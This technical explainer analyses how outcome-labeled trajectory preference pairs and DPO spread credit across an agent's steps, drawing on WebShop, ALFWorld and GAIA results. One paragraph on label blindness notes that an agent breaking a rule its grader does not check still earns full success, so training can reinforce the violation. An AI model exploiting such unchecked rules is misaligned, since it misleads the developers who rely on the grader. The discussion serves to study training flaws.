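# Credit assignment flaws in outcome-labeled trajectory preference pairs

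## How trajectory preference pairs are made and trained on

Developers who train language models to carry out tasks often have records of thousands of attempts, each with little more than a label for how it ended. One common way to learn from these records is to pair two attempts at the same task, mark the better one as preferred, and train the model to make that attempt more likely and the other less likely. The label applies to the whole attempt and does not identify the actions that made it succeed or fail. Reinforcement learning researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the result.

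### A shopping task

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools or another environment, such as a web browser or a command line. A program executes each action the model writes and adds the resulting text to the model's input before the model writes the next action. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online store. The task is to buy a hair growth treatment "in the color 3pc" for less than 40 dollars. One agent searched for "hair growth treatment 3pc", opened a product that looked right and bought it. It scored 0.5 out of 1 because it hadn't selected the color option. Another agent, which had more training, ran the same search and opened the same product, but clicked "3pcs" before buying and scored 1.0.

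Each of these runs is a trajectory, the complete record of an agent's actions on a task and the observations that came back (here, search results and product pages). A step is one action plus any reasoning the agent wrote before it, so the weaker run has three steps and the better one has four. The score is an outcome label, which grades only the end result. Marking the 1.0 run as chosen and the 0.5 run as rejected makes them a preference pair. Song and colleagues printed these two runs to compare two agents, not as training data, but their training pairs have the same form.

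### From imitation to comparison

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good trajectories. Write $u$ for the task instruction, $a_t$ for the agent's step number $t$, and $h_t$ for everything that came before that step: the instruction, the earlier steps and the observations. The model, seen as a rule for choosing the next step, is a policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The log-probability that it assigns to a trajectory $e$ is a sum over steps:

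$$\log \pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

SFT adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible on the trajectories to be imitated.

The observations appear in $h_t$ but have no term in the sum because the store wrote them, not the agent. In practice, a program applies a mask to each token (a word or a fragment of one), with 1 for tokens that the agent wrote and 0 for the instruction and the observations. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents to answer physics questions about videos, states that tool output stays in the model's input and is excluded only from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Likewise, the agent here reads the product page but gets no training signal for predicting it.

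Comparison needs a model of preference as well. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If the chosen trajectory $e_w$ and the rejected trajectory $e_l$ have rewards $r(u,e_w)$ and $r(u,e_l)$, the probability that $e_w$ wins is

$$P(e_w \succ e_l \mid u) = \sigma\big(r(u,e_w) - r(u,e_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. With rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, the better shopping run wins with a probability of about 62%.

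Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this into a loss without a separate reward model. It starts from a standard goal of reinforcement learning: find a policy that earns high reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away from it. That problem has an exact solution,

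$$\pi^*(e \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)\, \exp\!\big(r(u,e)/\beta\big)$$

and solving it for the reward gives

$$r(u,e) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u).$$

The term $Z(u)$ sums over every trajectory the agent could possibly produce, so nobody can compute it. But it depends only on the task. Both members of a pair attempt the same task, and when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, $Z(u)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

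$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}\right]\right)$$

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen run by 5 and lowers that of the rejected run by 5. The bracket is then 10, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it also falls if both runs become less likely but the rejected run's log-probability falls further. The size of the original rewards doesn't affect the loss, so a pair scored 1.0 against 0.5 is treated the same as a pair scored 1.0 against 0.

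The derivation treats a trajectory as if the agent alone produced it. This is harmless when the same action always returns the same observation, and Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explicitly make this assumption for code execution in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*. On the live web, the same query can return different pages, so the derivation holds only approximately and the label partly reflects chance variation in the environment.

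### Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization

Song and colleagues combined these parts into Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), which later work often treats as the standard trajectory-level method. They started with expert trajectories, which for WebShop came from human demonstrations and from GPT-4 runs that scored above 0.7. To make a base agent, they fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to imitate these trajectories.

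The base agent then attempted every training task once, 1,938 of them in WebShop, and the environment scored each attempt. For each task, the researchers compared the agent's run with the expert's, marked the one with the higher reward as chosen and the other as rejected, and discarded the pair if the rewards were equal. The expert's run usually has the higher reward, but it may not, because expert runs in WebShop can be imperfect. Discarding ties removes the tasks on which the agent already matches the expert's reward.

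DPO then trains the agent on the pairs, with a learning rate one tenth of that used for imitation and a frozen copy of the current agent as the reference policy. The updated agent attempts the same tasks again, and its new mistakes provide pairs for another round, with a frozen copy of the updated agent as the reference. Song and colleagues used two rounds for WebShop and one for the household tasks of ALFWorld because performance declined with further rounds. In WebShop, the average reward rose from 63.1 out of 100 after imitation to 67.4.

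What an outcome label can contain depends on how the environment grades, and four test environments recur in this research:

- WebShop gives partial credit when the agent buys something, according to how well the product's attributes and price match the instruction.
- ALFWorld sets household chores in a text-based simulated home, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere, and reports only success or failure.
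- GAIA asks questions that take several steps of reasoning and tool use, and grades the final answer; Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, follow a common practice in using its 103 text-only questions.
- τ-bench puts the agent in a customer-service conversation with a simulated customer, under a written company policy, and grades mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one.

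### Expert runs and the agent's own runs

A typical ETO pair in WebShop contrasts a run by a person or GPT-4 with a run by a seven-billion-parameter model. The two runs can differ in phrasing, habits and length as well as correctness, and DPO raises the probability of whatever text the chosen run contains.

The alternative is to sample several runs from one agent and pair the better with the worse. This removes the large differences that come from pairing runs by different agents. When runs are labeled only as success or failure, a task yields a pair only if the agent sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. Song and colleagues tried this in WebShop with a model that had seen no expert runs. Training on its own preference pairs alone lowered its average reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning it on its own successful runs raised the reward to 48.4, and adding preference pairs after that raised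 it to 51.2. Pairs of an agent's own runs seem to help only once the agent is fairly competent.

Many recent projects mix the two sources. In *Agent-RLVR*, Da, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent attempt 817 software repair tasks and ran unit tests on the results. When an attempt failed, a stronger model wrote hints, such as a plan or a pointer to the right file, and the agent tried again. A hinted run that passed became the chosen member of a pair, and an unhinted failure became the rejected one. The training data also included runs that the stronger model produced itself.

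*TriPhysBench* samples several continuations from partway through a run, after the agent has retrieved the physical quantity it needs. Two candidates can therefore share their opening steps, which the mask removes from the loss. A chosen run must also reach a minimum score from a judge model that rates the written solution. The paper's stated reason is that a correct answer does not verify each claim leading to it.

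### Use in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues call preference pairs a "widely adopted" strategy for training agents after their initial language training, and recent coding and research agents have been trained this way. Yu and colleagues trained agents for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, on pairs in which the preferred run's final code passes the unit tests and the other run's code fails them. They used stored pairs mainly because this takes less computation and engineering effort than online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from fresh runs generated throughout training.

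*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies the recipe to command-line agents. It ran its agent twice in each of 602 synthetic environments and labeled the run that passed the larger fraction of automatic checks as chosen. It discarded environments where the two runs tied. The loss was a variant of DPO that gives later steps less weight on a fixed schedule, regardless of what each step did.

*MiroThinker* (2025), an agent that searches the web to answer research questions, is trained in three stages: SFT on expert runs, DPO on pairs of runs from the SFT model, then online reinforcement learning. The pairs rank whole runs by whether the final answer is correct. The developers left out rules about the number of steps or the form of the plan because they found that such rules "introduce systematic biases". They did apply quality filters, which require a chosen run to have coherent reasoning and an explicit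 plan, and a rejected run to reach a valid final answer. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) keeps this preference stage almost unchanged. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) has no single correct answer to check, so it uses a judge model to score the agent's answers. When two answers score equally, the one that took more searches is labeled as chosen.

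The reported gains from adding a preference stage after imitation vary and are often small. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, the average pass rate over three benchmarks rose from 13.7% to 14.5%. Da and colleagues reached 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.8% for a model that had only imitated passing runs, with a reported standard deviation of about 3.5 points on each figure. The three models in *TriPhysBench* gained between 1 and 9 points in answer score on a test of 110 questions, where the standard error is close to 5 points. None of these experiments measures how much the whole-run label limits the agents' performance separately from other factors, such as the small number of training tasks.

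Switching to online reinforcement learning does not by itself make the label finer. Both MiroThinker versions use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in their last stage. In GRPO, the model makes a group of runs at the same task, and each run gets credit according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, points out that every token in a run receives the same credit. Agent runs often last from 10 to more than 100 turns, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

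Suppose a developer trained on the two shopping runs as a pair. Both agents typed the same search, opened the same product, and misremembered the 40-dollar limit as 50 in their reasoning. The runs don't diverge until the third step, where one agent clicked "3pcs" and the other bought the item at once. Trajectory-level DPO, which is DPO on pairs of whole trajectories, would give the pair a single preference label, with no separate judgment of each step. The same search would appear in both the chosen and rejected runs, and the chosen run would include the budget mistake. Song and colleagues list a related limitation of ETO, which treats a failed run as wrong from its first action, even though a real agent may go wrong only partway through. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, calls pairing whole runs a "tempting shortcut" and objects that "a failed trajectory is usually mostly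 correct, with one bad step".

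## How one outcome label is spread over every step

The DPO loss for a pair has no separate term for each step, but training on it changes the probability of every step the agent took. The size of each change depends on the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights alters the loss fastest. The gradient for a single pair doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Averaged over many pairs, it can distinguish them much better, but only under conditions that real training data often don't meet.

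### The gradient for one pair

Write $m$ for the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss: $\beta$ times the gap between the chosen and the rejected run's log-probability ratios. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(m)$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid h^w_t) \;-\; \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid h^l_t)\right]$$

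where $w$ marks the steps of the chosen run and $l$ those of the rejected run. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this formula for whole responses, and splitting each log-probability into steps gives the version for agents.

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction that makes one step more likely. The same number, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, multiplies every term. Training therefore pushes up the probability of every step in the chosen run and pushes down that of every step in the rejected run, with equal weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) names this as the main limitation of trajectory-level DPO.

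The shared weight changes during training. At the start $m$ is zero and $\sigma(-m)$ is one half, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is 0.05. By the time the gap in log-probability ratios reaches 10, the weight has fallen to about 0.027. The weighting makes the model learn most from pairs it still ranks wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it. But each pair has a single weight, so when it shrinks, it shrinks for every step in both runs, regardless of which steps produced the gap.

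The equal treatment has one exception. If the two runs begin with identical steps and observations, each shared step appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two terms cancel. Once a word of reasoning or a line of tool output differs, the same command later in both runs no longer cancels completely, because the histories before it differ.

### A five-step example

Suppose an agent has to report a shop's total sales for June from a folder of files. Its two runs go as follows:

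- Chosen: list the files, print the first rows of the sales file, keep the rows for June, add up the amounts, report the total.
- Rejected: list the files, load the whole sales file, keep the rows for May, add up the amounts, report the total.

The only bad step is the May filter. Printing the first rows and loading the whole file work equally well, and adding up the amounts is right in either run.

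In the first update, the pushes on the listing step cancel. The other four chosen steps each get a push of +0.05, and the other four rejected steps each get −0.05. The May filter therefore gets the same penalty as loading the file. The step that adds up the amounts gets +0.05 after a June filter and −0.05 after a May filter. These two pushes offset each other to the extent that the network treats the two histories alike, which the loss does not guarantee.

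### What many pairs teach on average

A harmless step should appear in both successful and failed runs, so the updates that raise and lower its probability might cancel over enough pairs. We can check this in the most favorable case, which has one task and a label $R$ that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent succeeds with probability $p$. The developer draws chosen runs at random from the agent's successes and rejected runs at random from its failures. Training has just begun, so the policy still equals the reference policy and the shared weight is $\beta/2$ for every pair.

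A successful run $e$ then has probability $\pi(e)/p$ of being the chosen one, and a failed run has probability $\pi(e)/(1-p)$ of being the rejected one. The average update is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{R}{p}-\frac{1-R}{1-p}\right)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right] = \frac{\beta}{2p(1-p)}\,\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi}\!\left[(R-p)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\right]$$

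For a given history $h$ and action $a$, averaging the label $R$ over everything that might happen afterwards gives $Q(h,a)$, the probability that the agent succeeds if it takes $a$ after $h$ and then carries on as usual. The net weight on that action is proportional to $Q(h,a) - p$, where $p$ is the task's overall success rate. Training therefore raises the probability of actions that lead to success more often than $p$ and lowers the probability of the rest.

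This is already far better than the treatment of a single pair, but it looks wrong for some steps. Suppose the agent in the sales example picks the right month 60% of the time, makes no other mistakes and never notices a wrong filter. Then $p$ is 0.6. Once the agent has filtered for June, success is certain, yet adding up the amounts still gets a weight of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$.

This extra weight does no harm on average. After a June filter, every action the agent might take has a weight of 0.4, and the probabilities of all actions at a given point must sum to one, so it is impossible to raise them all. In symbols, for any number $b(h)$ that depends on the history but not on the action,

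$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\, b(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid h) = b(h)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h) = 0.$$

Any other such number can therefore replace $p$ without changing the average update. The most useful choice is the state value $V(h)$, the probability that the current agent succeeds from that point. The advantage, $A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$, measures how much an action raises or lowers the chance of success compared with the agent's average action there. The table compares the three quantities for the sales task.

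| Step | Push from the single pair | $Q - p$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files (both runs) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Print the first rows (chosen) | +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Load the whole file (rejected) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the rows for June (chosen) | +0.05 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Keep the rows for May (rejected) | −0.05 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Add up and report after June filter (chosen) | +0.05 each | +0.4 each | 0 |
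| Add up and report after May filter (rejected) | −0.05 each | −0.6 each | 0 |

Weighting each step by its advantage gives the policy gradient, the direction that raises the agent's success rate fastest. So under these conditions, the first DPO update points, on average, in the same direction as it would if every step's value were known perfectly, even though it uses only outcome labels.

Two papers reach the same structure from reinforcement learning. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) start from a policy gradient with success-or-failure rewards and derive $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the gradients for winning and losing continuations. This differs from DPO's gradient only in the weight. Truong and colleagues likewise argue that DPO and GRPO share the same pairwise direction. However, GRPO draws fresh runs as the agent changes, while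 DPO on stored pairs is guaranteed to follow this direction only at the first update.

The factor $1/(p(1-p))$ matters when a dataset covers many tasks. With one pair per task, the factor is about five times as large for a task the agent solves 5% of the time as for one it solves half the time. If the developer instead samples two runs per task and keeps them only when one succeeds and one fails, the chance of keeping a pair is $2p(1-p)$, which cancels the factor. The average update then follows the ordinary success rate across tasks.

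### Noise, pair-construction bias and label blindness

The favorable case fails in several ways, and they call for different remedies. It helps to sort the resulting errors by what would remove them:

- Noise is error that would average out if the developer kept collecting fresh runs and pairing them in the same way.
- Pair-construction bias is error that remains however many pairs there are, because of how the developer chose which runs to pair. Building the pairs differently, with the same labels, would remove it.
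- Label blindness is error that remains even with unlimited, well-built pairs, because the outcome label is the same for behaviors that the developer would want to tell apart.

The training signal for each step is noisy because few runs share the same history. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. The outcome of one run has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the measured effect reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 400 runs through that step. ETO collected one run per task in each round and *LiteCoder-Terminal* collected two per environment, and after a few steps of free text an agent hardly ever returns to exactly the same history. Training may well make the same step more likely because of one run and less likely because of another, a conflict that researchers can measure when runs overlap. Any learning depends on the network generalizing from one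 history to similar ones.

Longer runs make this worse. If one step decides the outcome, all the others still get pushes that are zero only on average. The variances of these pushes add up, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of neutral steps, while the useful signal stays the same size. Going from 25 neutral steps to 100 doubles the noise, so it takes about four times as many runs to reach the same precision. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *InT* for reinforcement learning in mathematics, where solutions have hundreds of steps and the noise can overwhelm the signal.

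Subtracting the state value $V(h)$ instead of $p$ would remove some of this noise. The weight on a step in a single run is then $R - V(h)$, which is zero once the outcome is settled, as it is when the agent adds up the amounts. Neutral steps before that point still get noisy pushes. For example, printing the first rows has a weight of +0.4 in a successful run and −0.6 in a failed one. Replacing $R$ with $Q(h,a)$ as well turns the weight into the advantage, which is zero for every neutral step in every run. Step-level methods are meant to keep the same average while reducing the variance in this way. But they require estimates of these values, and poor estimates can introduce new errors.

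The result fails when the chosen runs come from an expert, whether a person or a stronger model, and more data can't fix this. The net weight on a step is then proportional to how often it occurs in the expert's runs minus how often it occurs in the agent's failures, which leaves out the chance of success after the step. Suppose an expert always prints the first rows of the sales file, while the agent does so in half of its runs, with no effect on success. Printing the rows then gets a weight of 0.5, in the same units as the table's values before scaling by $p(1-p)$, and more expert runs would not change that. If the chosen runs were the agent's own successes, the weight would be zero.

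The shared weight $\sigma(-m)$ makes this worse. If the model can separate the expert's run from its own by phrasing alone, the gap grows quickly and the weight shrinks. At a gap of 50 with $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is about 1% of its starting value. The step that caused the failure then gets almost no further update, even if the model's probability of taking it has barely changed.

The standard DPO procedure avoids this mismatch by sampling both responses from the reference policy. When the model that produced the responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fitting the reference policy to the preferred responses to narrow the mismatch. The imitation stage in ETO has a similar effect because it moves the agent toward the expert's behavior before any comparison starts, but the expert's runs still aren't a random sample of the agent's successes.

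A recorded expert may also know things the record leaves out. Zhang proves that even the sign of a step's effect can be impossible to determine from text histories, actions and outcomes. Suppose a support worker can see a warning light that the log omits. The worker sends a refund when the light is on and a replacement when it is off, and every case ends well. The log is consistent with a world in which refunds always work and replacements work only with the light off. It is equally consistent with one in which replacements always work and refunds work only with the light on. An agent's own runs are safer in this respect if the log contains everything the agent read, because the agent's choice can't depend on a light it never saw.

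Filters can create bias even when all runs come from one agent. MiroThinker's filters require every chosen run to contain an explicit plan, so such plans get a positive weight whether or not they help. Rejected runs never end without an answer, so the pairs never directly discourage that ending. A developer may want the preference for explicit plans, but it comes from the filter rather than the outcome label.

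Making many passes over stored pairs causes two problems. The extra passes add no runs, so they can't average out noise, and the model fits that noise more closely instead. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum, because the successful run wins every time in outcome-labeled data. The Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 1 and 0 predicts that the failed run would win 27% of comparisons, and reversals at that rate would keep the gap finite. The stored runs also go stale, because they record what an earlier version of the agent did. The updated agent may make new mistakes that no rejected run contains, while training keeps penalizing old ones. Collecting new runs between rounds, as ETO does, reduces this mismatch.

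Label blindness is a flaw in $R$ itself. Everything in the derivation, including $Q$, $V$ and the advantage, depends only on the probability of getting the success label. If the agent breaks a rule that the grader doesn't check, the run still counts as a full success, so the policy gradient doesn't discourage the violation and may even reinforce it. Estimating $Q$ more precisely doesn't fix this, and neither does scoring each step by how often runs that continue from it get the same label.

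*The Critical Horizon* (2026), which studies inspection in multi-stage processes, gives a principle that covers both noise and blindness. A learner that sees only outcomes can test whether a step was valid only through the step's effect on the distribution of outcomes. The test takes many runs if that effect is small, and no number of runs is enough if there is no effect.

Training only on outcomes can also lead a model to produce information about individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes models that are trained this way and write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. If the final outcome depends closely on whether the individual steps are correct, and the model predicts that outcome with few errors, its reasoning must contain information about the steps. This guarantee weakens when step correctness determines success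 only indirectly.

### DPO as an implicit value function

The first update is only the start of training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, ask what a DPO model has learned at the end, and their answer is that it contains a value function for every token. They treat writing as a sequence of decisions in which the state $s_t$ is all the text so far and the action $a_t$ is the next token. For the policy $\pi^*$ that best trades reward against drift from the reference policy, they show that

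$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward for that token and $V^*$ is the reward that $\pi^*$ can expect from a given point on, minus the price of drifting. When the only reward comes at the end, the left-hand side for every earlier token is simply the change in value that the token causes. Adding the equation up over a whole run makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the run's total reward minus the value of the starting point. Both runs in a pair start from the same task, so the starting value drops out of the comparison, as $Z(u)$ did in the original derivation.

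In the sales example, this ideal solution assigns credit perfectly, even though the label covers the whole run. With rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, it raises the probability of the June filter from 60% to more than 99.99% and leaves the other steps unchanged.

The correct split of credit is difficult to learn from finite data. For a single pair, the loss is the same whether a gap of 10 comes entirely from the filter step or 1.25 comes from each of the eight steps that the runs don't share. Training can distinguish these two solutions only by using other pairs in which the same steps appear in different combinations.

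There is little direct evidence that DPO divides credit correctly. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted two errors, a salary of 250,000 dollars and a management position, in a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The model's token-level rewards changed at the two errors and little elsewhere. This result is promising, but it is qualitative and based on a few examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study. A summary is also much shorter than an agent's run and involves no tools.

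The theory relies on assumptions that don't fit agents well. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to summed token rewards, both runs must start from the same state and reach an end, and the current state and action must determine the next state. Live search violates the last assumption. When it happens to return a bad page, the value drops through no fault of the agent, and that drop doesn't cancel between the two runs. DPO can account for the drop only through the probabilities of the agent's own steps.

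The same paper explains why chosen steps may not end up more likely, even though training pushes them up. The log-ratio of the trained model to the reference policy, averaged over text the reference would write, is negative whenever the two differ. If the reference policy was trained to imitate the chosen runs, as in ETO, those runs should on average become less likely. Probability moves to text outside the data, which the paper warns could lead to overfitting.

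The choice of explicit step score also matters. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that an agent that maximizes the sum of its advantages, measured for any fixed policy, also maximizes the original reward. They also construct a case in which maximizing summed $Q$ values instead loses at least a third of the achievable reward. To see why, suppose that one opening move leads to a position where the current agent succeeds half the time but a perfect second move always succeeds, and another leads to a 90% chance of success whatever happens next. The $Q$ values sum to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 along the first path and 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 along the second, so the sum favors the worse path. Summing advantages cancels the intermediate value, so the first path scores higher.

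### How many trajectories a whole-run label costs

Statistical theory offers bounds on how much data it takes to recover step-level information from whole-run labels. Jia and colleagues study learning from a fixed set of $n$ runs, each $H$ steps long, where every step has a hidden reward and the label is the sum. Their method fits a reward to each step so that the sums match the labels, then passes these estimates to any algorithm that needs step-level rewards. The added error is at most of order

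$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The important term is $C_{\text{sa}}$, which measures coverage: the largest ratio between how often the policy under evaluation takes some action in some state and how often the data contain that action in that state.

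Earlier analyses often needed coverage of whole trajectories, which is much harder to get. For example, suppose the data come from an agent that picks one of two tools at random at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always picks the first tool. If a state consists only of the step number, the data contain the target's choice half the time at every step, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2, but only about one run in a million matches the target at all 20 steps.

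The proof relies on different runs passing through the same states. Within one run, the estimated reward could be too high at one step and too low at another, so that the errors cancel. But if many runs reach and leave the same state by different routes, the data contain other combinations of those steps in which the errors don't cancel. Jia and colleagues conclude that whole-run labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, apart from factors that grow polynomially with $H$, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. They extend the bound to DPO under further assumptions, including deterministic transitions, with an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

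The paper itself notes a large qualification for language-model agents. When the state contains all the text so far, runs that diverge never reach the same state again, so state coverage becomes as demanding as trajectory coverage. In the 20-step example, $C_{\text{sa}}$ rises from 2 to about a million. Two agents may reach the same product page by different searches, but under the theorem they are in different states. The favorable bound applies to an agent only if some compact state, such as the contents of a database, captures everything relevant to what comes next.

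*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with whole-run labels takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs in the worst case, where $H$ is the number of steps per run, and that no algorithm can do better. The known lower bound with step labels is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ appears even in a chain with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions, so it comes only from compressing $H$ rewards into one number. For 50-step runs, that suggests whole-run labels need about 50 times as much data, ignoring constants. The upper bound for preference pairs has the same leading dependence on $H$. These guarantees are for an algorithm that fits explicit reward and value functions and guards against poorly covered actions,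 which trajectory-level DPO does not do.

Both results assume that the label is a sum of step rewards. Many agent tasks are closer to requiring every step to succeed, and Ren and Xie prove that the number of runs needed can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, $H$. Getting the expected shortfall below one eighth can require at least $2^{H-2}$ runs, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps. A combination lock has this structure, because a failed attempt shows only that at least one digit was wrong. The bound describes data from an agent that almost never succeeds. Preference training on the agent's own runs would skip such a task, because there would be no success to mark as chosen. Adding an expert's run supplies a success, but it also puts the expert's habits on the chosen side of the pair.

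## Correct steps punished in failed trajectories

When an agent takes nine correct steps and fails on the tenth, trajectory-level DPO penalizes all ten. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in ETO. If they knew which action was the first bad one, they would collect expert steps only from that point on, but most environments don't provide this information. The problem was still open in November 2026, when Chen, Tao and colleagues wrote in *BLPO* that giving every action the same score suppresses useful steps in failed runs.

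Other pairs can cancel this penalty, but whether they do depends on which runs the developer pairs.

### When the penalty doesn't cancel

Suppose the agent that totals a shop's June sales always loads the whole file, which works, and then filters and adds correctly, but copies the total wrongly into the report in 40% of its runs. If the developer pairs the agent's successes with its failures, the loading step appears equally often in the preferred and rejected trajectories, so the updates that raise and lower the step's probability cancel on average.

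ETO pairs the agent's runs with an expert's and discards ties, so here only the agent's failures remain in the data. If the expert prints the first rows instead of loading the file, the loading step appears only in rejected runs. This pair-construction bias gives the loading step a net weight of −1, the same as the copying error that caused the failure. On this scale, a step that appears in every chosen run and no rejected run gets +1.

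*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that a single DPO update makes a response more likely if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and less likely if it wins them less often. A failed run that never wins a comparison therefore keeps becoming less likely. The effect weakens as the gap between the failed run and the preferred one grows, but each new round of ETO restores it because the updated agent becomes the reference policy, which resets the gap to zero. As the agent improves, its remaining failures should also contain more correct steps, so more of the penalty falls on those steps.

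Punishing correct steps hurts performance only when their probability moves to steps that don't work, rather than to other correct steps. An agent that stops loading the file and starts printing its first rows, for example, can still finish the task.

### Declines over repeated rounds

In ETO's own results, performance improved for two rounds and later declined in both WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary science experiments. In ALFWorld, the first round raised the success rate on familiar types of task from 60.0% to 68.6%, but after the second and third rounds the agent did worse than the SFT model it had started from.

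Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reran ETO as a baseline for their own method, Critical Step Optimization (CSO). CSO trains on single steps where a different action turns failure into success. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent for several rounds and tested it on the easiest level of GAIA. ETO helped at first, but by round three the agent scored below the 46.2% it had reached through imitation alone. CSO reached 61.5% by round two and held it in round three. Li and colleagues attribute ETO's decline to its uniform penalty on failed runs, which they say makes the agent "unlearn correct behaviors". The GAIA level they used has only 39 questions, so each one is worth 2.6 percentage points.

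Song and colleagues instead attribute their declines to overfitting, because every round uses the same tasks and expert runs, so the pairs vary little. They add that ALFWorld's success-or-failure score worsens the problem. The DPO loss ignores the size of the rewards, so a coarse score can affect training only through the pairs it produces. In ALFWorld, the agent's run can outscore the expert's only if the expert failed.

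Results in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) give some support for overfitting. The paper's method, IPR, adds step-level comparisons to ETO's whole-run pairs and also reuses the same tasks. Its WebShop reward rose from 63.6 in the first round to 71.3 in the fourth, then fell to 68.1 in the fifth. Finer credit assignment didn't prevent a decline, though IPR stayed above the imitation baseline in all three test environments. IPR's loss also includes an SFT term, which ETO's lacks.

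But overfitting to a small set of tasks doesn't explain all the evidence. ALFWorld declined first even though it had the most training tasks, with 3,321 compared with 1,938 for WebShop and 1,483 for ScienceWorld. The GAIA agent's training data contained 47,000 task-trajectory pairs, and CSO held steady while drawing on the same pool of tasks as ETO. Overfitting probably explains part of the original declines and less of the 2026 one. Test scores would fall under either explanation, so they can't distinguish between the two. The probabilities the model assigns to correct text are more informative.

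### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones, even as the loss decreases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. When both fall, other responses must become more likely. The displacement is called benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

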